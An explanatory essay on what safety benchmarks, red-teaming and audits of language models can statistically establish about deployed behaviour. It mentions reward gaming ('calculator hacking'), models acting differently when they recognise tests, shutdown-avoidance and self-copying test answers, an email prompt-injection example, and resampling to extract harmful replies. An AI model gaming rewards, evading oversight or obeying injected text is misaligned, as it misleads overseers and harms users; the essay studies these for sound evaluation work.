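# Whether audit and benchmark results can support claims about a deployed model's behaviour

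## What is tested, what is claimed, and the steps between them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to whatever someone types. Its developers test it before release and publish the results, often in a document called a system card. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that every major AI laboratory now does this, and that regulators have begun to treat the results as their main empirical basis for oversight. Most readers of a system card want to know what the model will do after release, when the public is using it.

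Whether test results can support claims about a deployed model's behaviour is an open question, and official bodies treat it as one. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) list as an unsolved problem how well evaluations before release predict a system's functioning, risks and effects after release. They also think people generalise some results beyond the test setting without justification.

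### The model and what surrounds it

Almost everyone who uses a model uses it through a product, such as a chat assistant. The company behind the product gives the model a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that it receives along with the user's words. The company also chooses settings, such as how much randomness goes into each reply, and usually adds safeguards, which are technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of the model. Many products also include tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A system that uses such tools in a loop and works out by itself how to reach a goal is called an agent.

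Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write a system's response as R = L(P; φ), where P is the prompt and φ is everything else the operator can adjust, including the system prompt and the randomness setting. Changing φ changes the system being tested, even if the model's name stays the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns in its *Best Practice* document (2026) that the same underlying model can also have materially different capabilities depending on which provider hosts it. The Network asks evaluators to record which provider they used and whether the safeguards were on.

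A test of the model alone would miss some harms that depend on the product around it. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI products, gives an example in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction to someone who uses an AI assistant to summarise their email. The assistant reads the message and produces a summary with a malicious link. The weakness lies partly in the model, which struggles to tell its operator's instructions from the text it is reading, but the harm occurs only because the assistant has access to the inbox. The paper also notes that one model can help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, with very different stakes.

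Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions make no sense until someone specifies the context. A phishing email, for example, looks like an ordinary email and is malicious because of the web page it links to, which the model never sees. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *ai safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections do belong in the model and others in the system around it. That seems right, and their dispute is mostly about where to put defences. Deployment means the model's use by real users or in real work, with its tools, instructions and safeguards in place, so a claim about deployed behaviour is about all of these together.

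### Benchmarks, red-teaming and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses a definition from earlier work, which adds that a community of researchers typically adopts the set as a shared way to compare models. AdvBench, a well-known example, contains 520 harmful requests. The tester sends each one to the model, and a judge (a person, or more often another language model) marks each reply as harmful or not. The result is a failure rate, the share of inputs on which the model did the undesired thing. Because the set is fixed, anyone can run it again later on another model, but it covers only the harms its makers thought of. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that cannot meet every objective.

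Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or by other models, to make a model fail. A 2023 US executive order, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes, called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this differs from running a safety benchmark, because a new capability can create a harm that no existing dataset covers. To find out whether a persuasive model could run a telephone scam, they built an automated scammer by writing a prompt that got the model to play the role and connecting the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software.

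Red teaming and benchmarking overlap in practice. Red teams now often report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as having worked, and AdvBench is a fixed collection of the kind of request a red team might send. The difference in purpose still matters. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI observe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that tests before release serve two intertwined goals: to stress the model in situations that will almost never arise, and to find out which misbehaviours will occur and how often. A prompt picked because it tends to break models is useful for the first goal but a poor guide to the second.

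"Audit" has a wide and a narrow meaning. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the wide one, in which independent outsiders with secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and examine the whole company, including its decision-making. In the narrow sense, an audit searches a model for faults and adapts its questions to what it finds. Williams and colleagues audit in this sense when they search simulated conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed. They report that such a search would have exposed "calculator hacking", a new way in which GPT-5.1 gamed its training reward, before that model's release. No benchmark could have included an item for this behaviour, because it was not yet known. But because an audit's questions are not fixed in advance, when it finds nothing, it is hard for a reader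 to judge how good the search was.

Predictions of behaviour concern the narrow sense. The wide sense is also relevant to them, because an auditor with access to the training process and the model's internals has evidence that no list of prompts and replies contains.

### What people claim from the results

Suppose a developer sends its chat assistant 520 harmful requests, and the judge finds no harmful replies. The developer then releases the assistant, which handles ten million conversations a day. What can the developer now claim about the deployed assistant on the basis of that test?

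It can say that the assistant gave no harmful answer to those 520 requests. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a descriptive statement, as distinct from an inferential or evaluative one. In their example, one attack method succeeds on 65 percent of attempts and another on 40 percent. Reporting those rates is descriptive. Saying that the first method would also succeed more often on untested attempts is an inference, and calling it "superior" is an evaluation, because it judges that this success rate captures what superiority means. Statements about deployed models nearly always go beyond description.

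A *rate claim* is a numerical claim about how often a failure will occur in use, such as "fewer than one in a hundred harmful requests will get a harmful answer". Later observation can prove it wrong.

A *comparative claim* says that the assistant is safer than the last version. It needs two results that measure the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues ask readers to imagine a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. That comparison would be invalid, and they find similar mismatches common in red-teaming studies. For example, one study might count an attack as a success only if it works on the first try, while another counts it if any of many tries works. Even a sound comparison doesn't show how safe the assistant is, since the last version may have been unsafe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for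 AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often argue "no worse than baseline" when nobody has formally certified the baseline system.

An *absence claim* is a claim that the model lacks some behaviour or aim altogether, for example that it cannot help with a certain weapon or has no hidden objectives. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, but finding none, however long the test, does not prove it without a further premise about the untested inputs.

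A *disposition claim* is a claim about how the model would act across conditions, including untested ones. Examples are "the assistant is honest" and "the assistant avoids causing harm". Such claims are common in everyday talk about AI models.

The clean result on 520 requests can support a rate claim, but it does not settle the disposition claim. Suppose two assistants both produced this result. Training has made one respond to the harm in a request, however the user words it, while the other has learned to refuse requests with a certain stock phrasing. Kaur calls the refusal of particular formulations behavioural safety, and the more general robustness structural safety. For further requests phrased like the 520, the developer can put the same limit on the failure rate of either assistant, but "it avoids causing harm" is true of at most one of them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language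 Models* (2026) makes the general point, under stated assumptions, that if a model's behaviour depends on cues that come with testing, a finite record may fit several accounts of what the model is disposed to do that differ only on conversations nobody ran.

### From the result to the claim

Lee and colleagues borrow three terms from older safety engineering. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence is an artefact (such as test data) that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. System cards tend to present plenty of evidence but cover the argument only briefly. For the chat assistant, the argument has to lead from 520 harmless replies to a claim about ten million conversations a day. It does this in four steps, any of which can fail while the others hold.

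**From the sample to all inputs of the tested kind.** *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ meaningfully, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the population. To infer population accuracy from benchmark accuracy, a tester needs enough inputs, drawn fairly from the population and roughly independent of each other. If someone wrote the 520 requests from a couple of dozen templates, they carry less information than 520 independent requests would.

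The tester must also say what the kind is, which is hard. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, refused a benchmark request for racist slurs and offered help with discriminatory language instead. A testing program then generated a variant of the request, which the model did not consistently refuse. The original refusal could belong to the kind "requests for slurs" or to the kind "requests for slurs in roughly these words", and the benchmark score would be the same in either case.

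**From test inputs to inputs in use.** People bring a chat assistant homework, spreadsheets, questions in Tagalog and long conversations that turn dark after many messages. A small share of them are attackers. Either the test inputs must represent this mixture, or there must be a justified assumption about how performance on the test relates to performance in use. Kaur shows that without such an assumption, a test that finds no failures places no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment, because the failures could all occur on kinds of input that the test barely covered. The assistant may well do better in deployment than on the test, since one that withstands 520 hostile requests could do better still with people who want recipes, but that is also an assumption that must be defended.

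**From the score to the named property.** Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named for. In a deliberately silly example, Chouldechova and colleagues define an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A tester could measure that with perfect precision and learn nothing about safety. They also say that most studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) equate safety with refusal. By that definition, an assistant that refused every request, including requests for first aid, would get a perfect result on the 520 test requests. People who care about safety must therefore be able to accept the definition, and the judge must apply it correctly. A judge that misses politely phrased harm can report a clean result for an assistant that gives harmful responses.

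**From behaviour under test to behaviour outside it.** The model must behave the same way when nobody is testing it. It may not do so if it can recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, uses the term "evaluability" for the degree to which results before deployment carry over to the deployed model. Results can also fail to carry over for other reasons. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), a report on an incident during testing, raises the possibility that the model's safety training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions about its situation. The developer may also change the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust the model and the software around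 it. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those stop holding.

Some claims need more of these steps than others. "Requests like these 520, put to the same system under the same conditions, will rarely get a reply that this judge marks as harmful" needs only the step from the sample to the kind of request. A similar claim about harm in ten million daily conversations needs all four. A claim that a behaviour is absent, or that the model has a disposition, needs all four for conditions that nobody has written down, so the steps alone may not be enough, however carefully a tester takes them.

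### The question in dispute

People still disagree about whether a good record alone can ever support the stronger claims, or whether someone must also know what produces the record.

Kaur thinks the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless is an overcorrection, and she compares them with drug trials. Early approvals relied too heavily on small trials in which nothing went wrong. After thalidomide, medicine kept using trials but learned to let each one support a claim in proportion to its power to detect harm. There is also some evidence that a model's behaviour in one area helps predict its behaviour in another. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored models on 37 behaviours and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on others. It suggested that a general score "might" predict untested behaviour, though at least one behaviour ran against the pattern.

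Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that even well-executed tests of behaviour cannot support claims such as the absence of hidden objectives. They accept that these tests are often adequate for narrower properties with moderate consequences, like demographic bias. They consider mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's workings from its internal computations, too immature to verify the stronger claims alone. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) makes the more modest demand that researchers label each headline claim by the level of evidence behind it: behavioural, functional or causal-mechanistic.

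Both sides would count the 520 harmless replies as evidence. If someone could show what in the assistant or its training produces the refusals, and that it responds to harm rather than to phrasing, the developer would have a reason to expect refusals for requests unlike those 520 too. Without that, the developer has only the record and an assumption that whatever produced it will keep working. The two sides disagree about whether that assumption is reasonable, and for which claims.

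## What a low failure rate on a test establishes

The developer in the running example sent its chat assistant 520 harmful requests, and the judge found no harmful replies. Assume for now that the 520 are a fair and independent sample of requests of their kind, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that the assistant responds to testers as it does to other users. Its true failure rate on such requests could still be above zero, and basic probability can be used to estimate how far above.

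### The highest rate that fits a clean test

Let p be the probability that the assistant gives a harmful reply to a request of this kind. The probability that it gives no harmful replies to n independent requests is then (1 − p)^n. With 520 requests, only about one test in 190 would produce no harmful replies if p were 1 percent, but 59 percent of tests would if p were 0.1 percent. A test with no harmful replies therefore makes a rate of 1 percent hard to believe, while 0.1 percent remains plausible.

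To get a bound, someone has to decide when a clean result becomes too improbable to accept. The usual choice is 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for 520 requests is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. With any higher rate, more than 95 percent of such tests would have turned up at least one failure. There is also a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the title "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" It makes the cost of a better bound easy to see, since halving the bound takes twice as many prompts.

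The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same idea to tests with some failures. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would have only a small stated probability. One failure in 520 would put the 95 percent upper bound at 0.91 percent, somewhat higher than the 0.57 percent for no failures. Readers should check whether a published interval is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, so its upper end for the test with no failures is 0.71 percent.

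If 1 percent of the assistant's ten million daily conversations contain a request of the tested kind, that makes 100,000 requests a day, and a failure rate of 0.57 percent would mean about 570 harmful replies. A test with no failures is compatible with that number, but also with fifty a day or none, so 570 is an upper bound rather than a forecast.

The 95 percent describes the reliability of the method. Developers who used this formula on many assistants would set the ceiling too low at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular assistant's failure rate is below 0.57 percent need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what one had reason to think before the test.

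To bring the ceiling down to one harmful reply a day, the developer would need about 300,000 clean prompts.

### Similar prompts and careless judges

All of this depends on the 520 requests being independent. Suppose the developer's staff wrote 52 templates and made ten variants of each. If the assistant refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the other nine, so those nine provide less evidence than nine independent requests would.

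Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. The correlation is zero if the outcomes are independent and one if all variants in a family always have the same outcome. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. Dividing 520 by 5.5 leaves about 95 effective trials, and 95 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3.1 percent on the failure rate. In the running example, this raises the upper bound from 570 harmful replies a day to about 3,100. A correlation of only 0.1 would leave 274 effective trials and a bound of 1.1 percent.

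Kaur warns that this substitution is rough, because the design effect corrects a variance and the formula does not strictly apply to a fractional number of trials. She prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. For the same 52 templates and the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 2.0 percent. The bound therefore depends on the method, but it is well above 0.57 percent under both. A test with no failures gives no information about the correlation ρ, since every family had the same result, so the developer has to estimate ρ from another source, such as runs on models that did fail.

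The bound also rises if the judge misses some harmful replies. If it misses 30 percent of them, it flags failures at a rate of 0.7p. The clean test then puts an upper bound of 0.57 percent on 0.7p, which means a bound of about 0.82 percent on p, or 820 replies a day.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) had two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, judge the same 35,005 replies to harmful requests as refusal, partial help or compliance. They agreed on 89 percent, which is less impressive than it sounds because most of the replies were plain refusals. Of the 2,915 replies that Claude labelled as compliance, Llama labelled 940 (32 percent) as refusals. No human checked which judge was right, so this doesn't measure either one's error rate. But it shows that two reasonable-looking judges can differ by as much as the 30 percent miss rate assumed in the example.

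Dividing by 0.7 is valid only if the judge misses 30 percent of the harmful replies that this assistant would give. A judge might detect crude harmful replies but miss polite ones. If most of the harmful replies used to check the judge were crude and the assistant is always polite, the judge could miss 90 percent of the assistant's harmful replies, and the bound would then be 5.7 percent.

### Asking the same question again

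Language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. The same model can therefore refuse a request once and answer it the next time, but most safety benchmarks test each request only once.

Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, across four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests drew more than one kind of reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority verdict of all twenty replies 92.5 percent of the time. Asking once was nearly good enough at temperature zero, where a single reply agreed with the majority of five tries 98.7 percent of the time, but agreement fell to 90.3 percent at the highest temperature.

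Some of this instability comes from the labels. When Larsen merged the "partial" category into one of the other two, the average share of requests with changing verdicts fell from 25 percent to 18 or 11, depending on which one. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and it's not obvious that a model should treat those as harmful. The judge added some noise too. It gave inconsistent verdicts on nine of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies. All four models are also small by current standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones are as unstable.

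If each request has its own probability of failure, a test with one reply per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate across requests. But the tester doesn't learn which requests are dangerous, and that matters because people can try again. A request that gets a harmful answer one time in ten will pass a single trial 90 percent of the time, but a user who sends it twenty times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Larsen looked at the 454 cases in which a model had complied with a request at least once in twenty tries. In 69 percent of them, someone repeating the request could expect to succeed within five attempts.

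*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports a wider gap. Broadwater ran about 90 prompts at temperature zero, first three times each and then a hundred times each. (A companion version, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), puts the number of prompts at about 225.) With three runs per prompt, two models looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.989 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 0.978 for Google's Gemma 3N E4B. With a hundred, 7.8 percent of GPT-OSS's replies and 19.5 percent of Gemma's counted as failures.

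Broadwater's explanation that shallow testing hides the difference can't be complete. The expected average is the same for three replies per prompt as for a hundred, and three replies to each of 90 prompts are enough to get fairly close to it. The scoring gave full marks for a safe reply, half marks for one that failed to refuse clearly, and nothing for a harmful or incoherent one. On that scale, Gemma's long-run average would be about 0.88, well short of 0.978. Something besides the number of samples probably differed between the two runs.

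These rates also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. If only harmful replies count, they fall to 1.3 percent for GPT-OSS and 5.4 percent for Gemma. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, while most of Gemma's were replies that hedged or changed the subject without explicitly refusing, which may or may not matter to the person deploying it.

Repeated sampling can also mislead readers of system cards. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a reply worse than a fixed refusal. The exact 95 percent interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those replies were worse than the refusal. A claim about deployment requires the rate per reply, because users receive individual replies, and nobody outside the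 company can calculate that rate from the card.

### Error bars on published scores

Many benchmark scores come with no statement of uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing results, reports that the same model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. In its reanalysis of one public comparison, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

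*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller, is the guidance that others tend to cite. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger population and recommends reporting the standard error under each score. For pass-or-fail questions, the standard error is the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/n, where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. The usual 95 percent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When questions come in related groups, Miller recommends adjusting the standard error for the grouping. In his figures for Anthropic models on two popular benchmarks, the adjusted standard error could be over three times the unadjusted one, and tripling the standard error has the same effect as removing eight ninths of the questions.

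The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of independent draws follows a bell curve more closely as the number of draws grows. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. Miller requires a "large number of questions", so part of the dispute is over what counts as large.

Whether the standard-error formula is reliable for a safety test depends at least as much on the number of failures as on the number of questions. In the clean test on 520 requests, the observed failure rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 percent, which would mean the developer had proved that the assistant never fails. With one failure in 520, the formula gives a range from −0.18 to 0.57 percent, about a quarter of which is impossible because a failure rate can't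 be negative. The exact two-sided interval runs from 0.005 to 1.07 percent. The formula gives these poor results even though 520 is more than a few hundred questions. If a model got 260 of 520 mathematics problems right, both methods would give roughly 46 to 54 percent.

Exact intervals also have critics, who say they are wider than necessary. A developer who wants an upper bound on harm can accept the extra width.

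### How far a clean result should move a belief

Failure rates above the upper bound would have made the test result surprising. A regulator may instead need to decide between two hypotheses, that the model is safe or that it is unsafe. The useful quantity for that decision is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 favours safety. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

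Kaur applies this to a developer who claims to have halved a model's harm rate, which she says is the improvement safety reports most often claim. Let "unsafe" mean a rate of 0.001 and "safe" a rate of 0.0005. The probability of no failures on 520 prompts is 59 percent if the model is unsafe and 77 percent if it is safe, so the ratio is 0.77. A result that a system card might present as a perfect score would therefore lower the probability that the model is unsafe only from 50 percent to 44 percent, for someone who started with even odds.

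If both rates are ten times higher, at 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the same clean test has a ratio of 0.07 and lowers the reader's probability that the higher rate is the true one from 50 percent to about 7 percent. Kaur's general result is that a clean test is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. The table gives her figures for how many clean prompts a tester needs, if the prompts are independent.

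| Failure rate in the unsafe case | Clean prompts needed to make a false pass less than 5 percent likely | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold against a model half as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The ratio depends on the pair of hypotheses as well as on the test. If "safe" still means a failure rate of 0.0005 but "unsafe" means 0.01, the 520 clean prompts give a ratio of about 0.007, which is strong evidence for the safe rate over the unsafe one. A developer who reports a likelihood ratio should therefore have to state which two rates it compares, and preferably choose them before running the test.

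Kaur also works out when a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one. For 520 prompts and a claim that the failure rate has been halved, the two results carry equal weight when the unsafe rate is 0.133 percent, or about one in 750. A single failure is stronger evidence below that rate, and a clean result is stronger above it, by a factor of 1.4 at 1 percent. She presents this as a corollary that people will not expect. It is correct but easy to overinterpret because, as she notes, a single failure is also evidence for the safer model once the rate exceeds 0.27 percent. A model with a 1 percent failure rate, for example, would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure is fewer than expected. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean result the stronger, only between 0.133 and 0.27 percent.

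None of this helps an absence claim, which a single reproducible failure still refutes.

Kaur then compares eight widely used test suites with these requirements. At a failure rate of 1 percent, seven of the eight have enough prompts to keep the chance of a false pass under 5 percent. At 0.1 percent, none of them do. A model with that failure rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59 percent of the time. The suites are worse at comparing two models. To detect a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent with 80 percent reliability, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. A tester would detect that drop 23 percent of the time with AdvBench and 19 percent of the time with HarmBench, which has 400 prompts.

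Kaur's calculation uses only the size of each suite, and she assumes the failure rates. One of the eight suites, XSTest, tests whether models refuse *harmless* requests, and another, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice quiz. She acknowledges all this, and defends the comparison by arguing that people cite all eight to support the same sort of claim. She works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that could gain from the conclusion that public benchmarks are not enough. But her code is public, and readers can check the main figures with a calculator.

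### What engineers concluded about aircraft software

Engineers had a version of this argument in the early 1990s about computers that fly aircraft and shut down reactors. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This was a reasonable requirement, because a fleet of a thousand aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over thirty years. The difficulty was in knowing whether a system had met it.

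Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not show that such software was reliable enough. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure and the program receives K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Seeing even one failure would therefore take over a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with ten thousand copies. Fixing faults during testing does not make it practical either, because the common faults turn up first and each later one takes longer to find.

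Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using a Bayesian method, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it using the test results. They found that, for an observer who starts with no information, a system that has run without failure for time t₀ has a probability of t₀/(t + t₀) of running without failure for a further time t. After a thousand hours without failure, for example, the chance of another thousand without failure is 50%.

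The same formula applies to the chat assistant, with requests in place of hours. After 520 clean requests, the chance that the next 520 will also be clean is one half. The chance that the first day's 100,000 requests will produce no harmful reply is 520/100,520, or about 0.5 percent.

Most people would object that they know something before the test begins, such as that the developer trained the assistant to refuse and that earlier versions refused well. Littlewood and Strigini take this Bayesian reply seriously. In their general formula, the chance of surviving a further time t after a failure-free test of length t₀ is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a, where a and b describe the observer's prior belief. When a is 1, the system has an even chance of surviving for a further b + t₀, so b is the number of failure-free hours with which the observer credits the system before the test. An observer who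 wants that figure to be a million hours after a test of one thousand must already have credited the system with 999,000, and the test has contributed almost nothing to theconclusion.

A strong prior can support a strong claim, but the prior itself needs evidence, and the obvious source is a good track record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no information should expect it to succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next will fall short. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes the next release is similar to the earlier ones, and they note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. Combining a good track record with a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, though in their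 view not dramatically more.

The international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so in practice they had to build separate safeguards around it.

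Later writers often cited the 1993 papers as proof of a fixed limit to what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected that reading. The limit depends on how much testing is practical for a given claim, and computers had become much faster and cheaper. Butler and Finelli had already calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough for a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to run in a test. Testing a flight computer to the same standard would take a million years.

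A chat assistant is closer to that slow program than to a flight computer, because testers can run many copies of it at once and most harms of interest do not have to be as rare as air crashes. Computing costs are unlikely to be the obstacle, since Broadwater put the price of generating and judging 11,250 replies from a small model at about a dollar, and a large company could afford 300,000 replies even at a hundred times that price.

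Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that once tests are easy to run in large numbers, the main source of doubt becomes whatever decides if each output was correct. For the assistant, that is the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand would produce about 300 false alarms over 300,000 replies, and someone would have to read every flagged reply to find out whether any was a real failure. The developer would also need 300,000 harmful requests that are not variants of one another, and AdvBench has 520.

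## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

A language model computes probabilities before it produces words, so a tester with access to them can see how close it came to answering a harmful request that it refused. Counting only harmful replies misses this, because every refusal counts the same. Several research groups have used these probabilities to estimate the chance of failures that never happened in their tests.

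### The probability of a reply nobody has seen

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every possible next token has a probability. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a harmful sentence has ten tokens and the model picks each one with probability 0.2, it will produce that sentence about once in ten million tries. A tester can calculate this by running the model once over the sentence, without waiting for the model to produce it.

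The probability of *any* harmful reply is much harder to calculate, because there are too many possible replies to check. The tester can instead send the same request many times and count the harmful replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests and five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they raised the temperature to 1 and sent each request 10,000 times, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

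Some of the 74 percent may be false alarms by the automated judge, though the low figure for Olmo suggests that these were rare.

A failure can be rare because the model seldom produces it on common inputs, or because the inputs that trigger it are rare. Suppose one assistant complies with any harmful request once in 10,000 tries. Another always complies with one odd kind of harmful request, which makes up one in 10,000 of the harmful requests it receives, and refuses all the others. Both have an average failure rate of 0.01 percent, but repeating an ordinary harmful request would eventually expose only the first.

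### Forecasting the worst request

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what happens when a model receives far more requests than were tested. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models. A request's elicitation probability is their term for the probability that it produces a given bad output. They found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of requests tends to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger.

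Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. It is roughly the highest value a developer should expect among n requests. A test with 1,000 requests gives a rough idea of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but a developer who expects 100,000 requests needs Q(100,000). To get there, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them:

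log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast of Q(n).

Suppose, for illustration, that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁹ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The exponent is therefore −4 for one request in 10,000 and about −2.7 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 requests is about 0.2 percent, some 2,000 times the highest in the test.

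Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes as the sample grows. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. The theory does not guarantee that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel shape, so the case for using it depends mainly on how accurate the forecasts are.

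The main tests concerned ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each, a model wrote 100,000 requests designed to get instructions out of another model. The bad output was usually one fixed sentence containing a key piece of information, because calculating its probability takes little compute. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the true maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

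On average, the forecast of the highest probability was wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. It was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, with 86 percent of those extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. This happened 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

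The same approach did better on misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average forecast error was 0.06 orders of magnitude. It rose to 0.19 on the questions that need a forecast, where no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does in real work.

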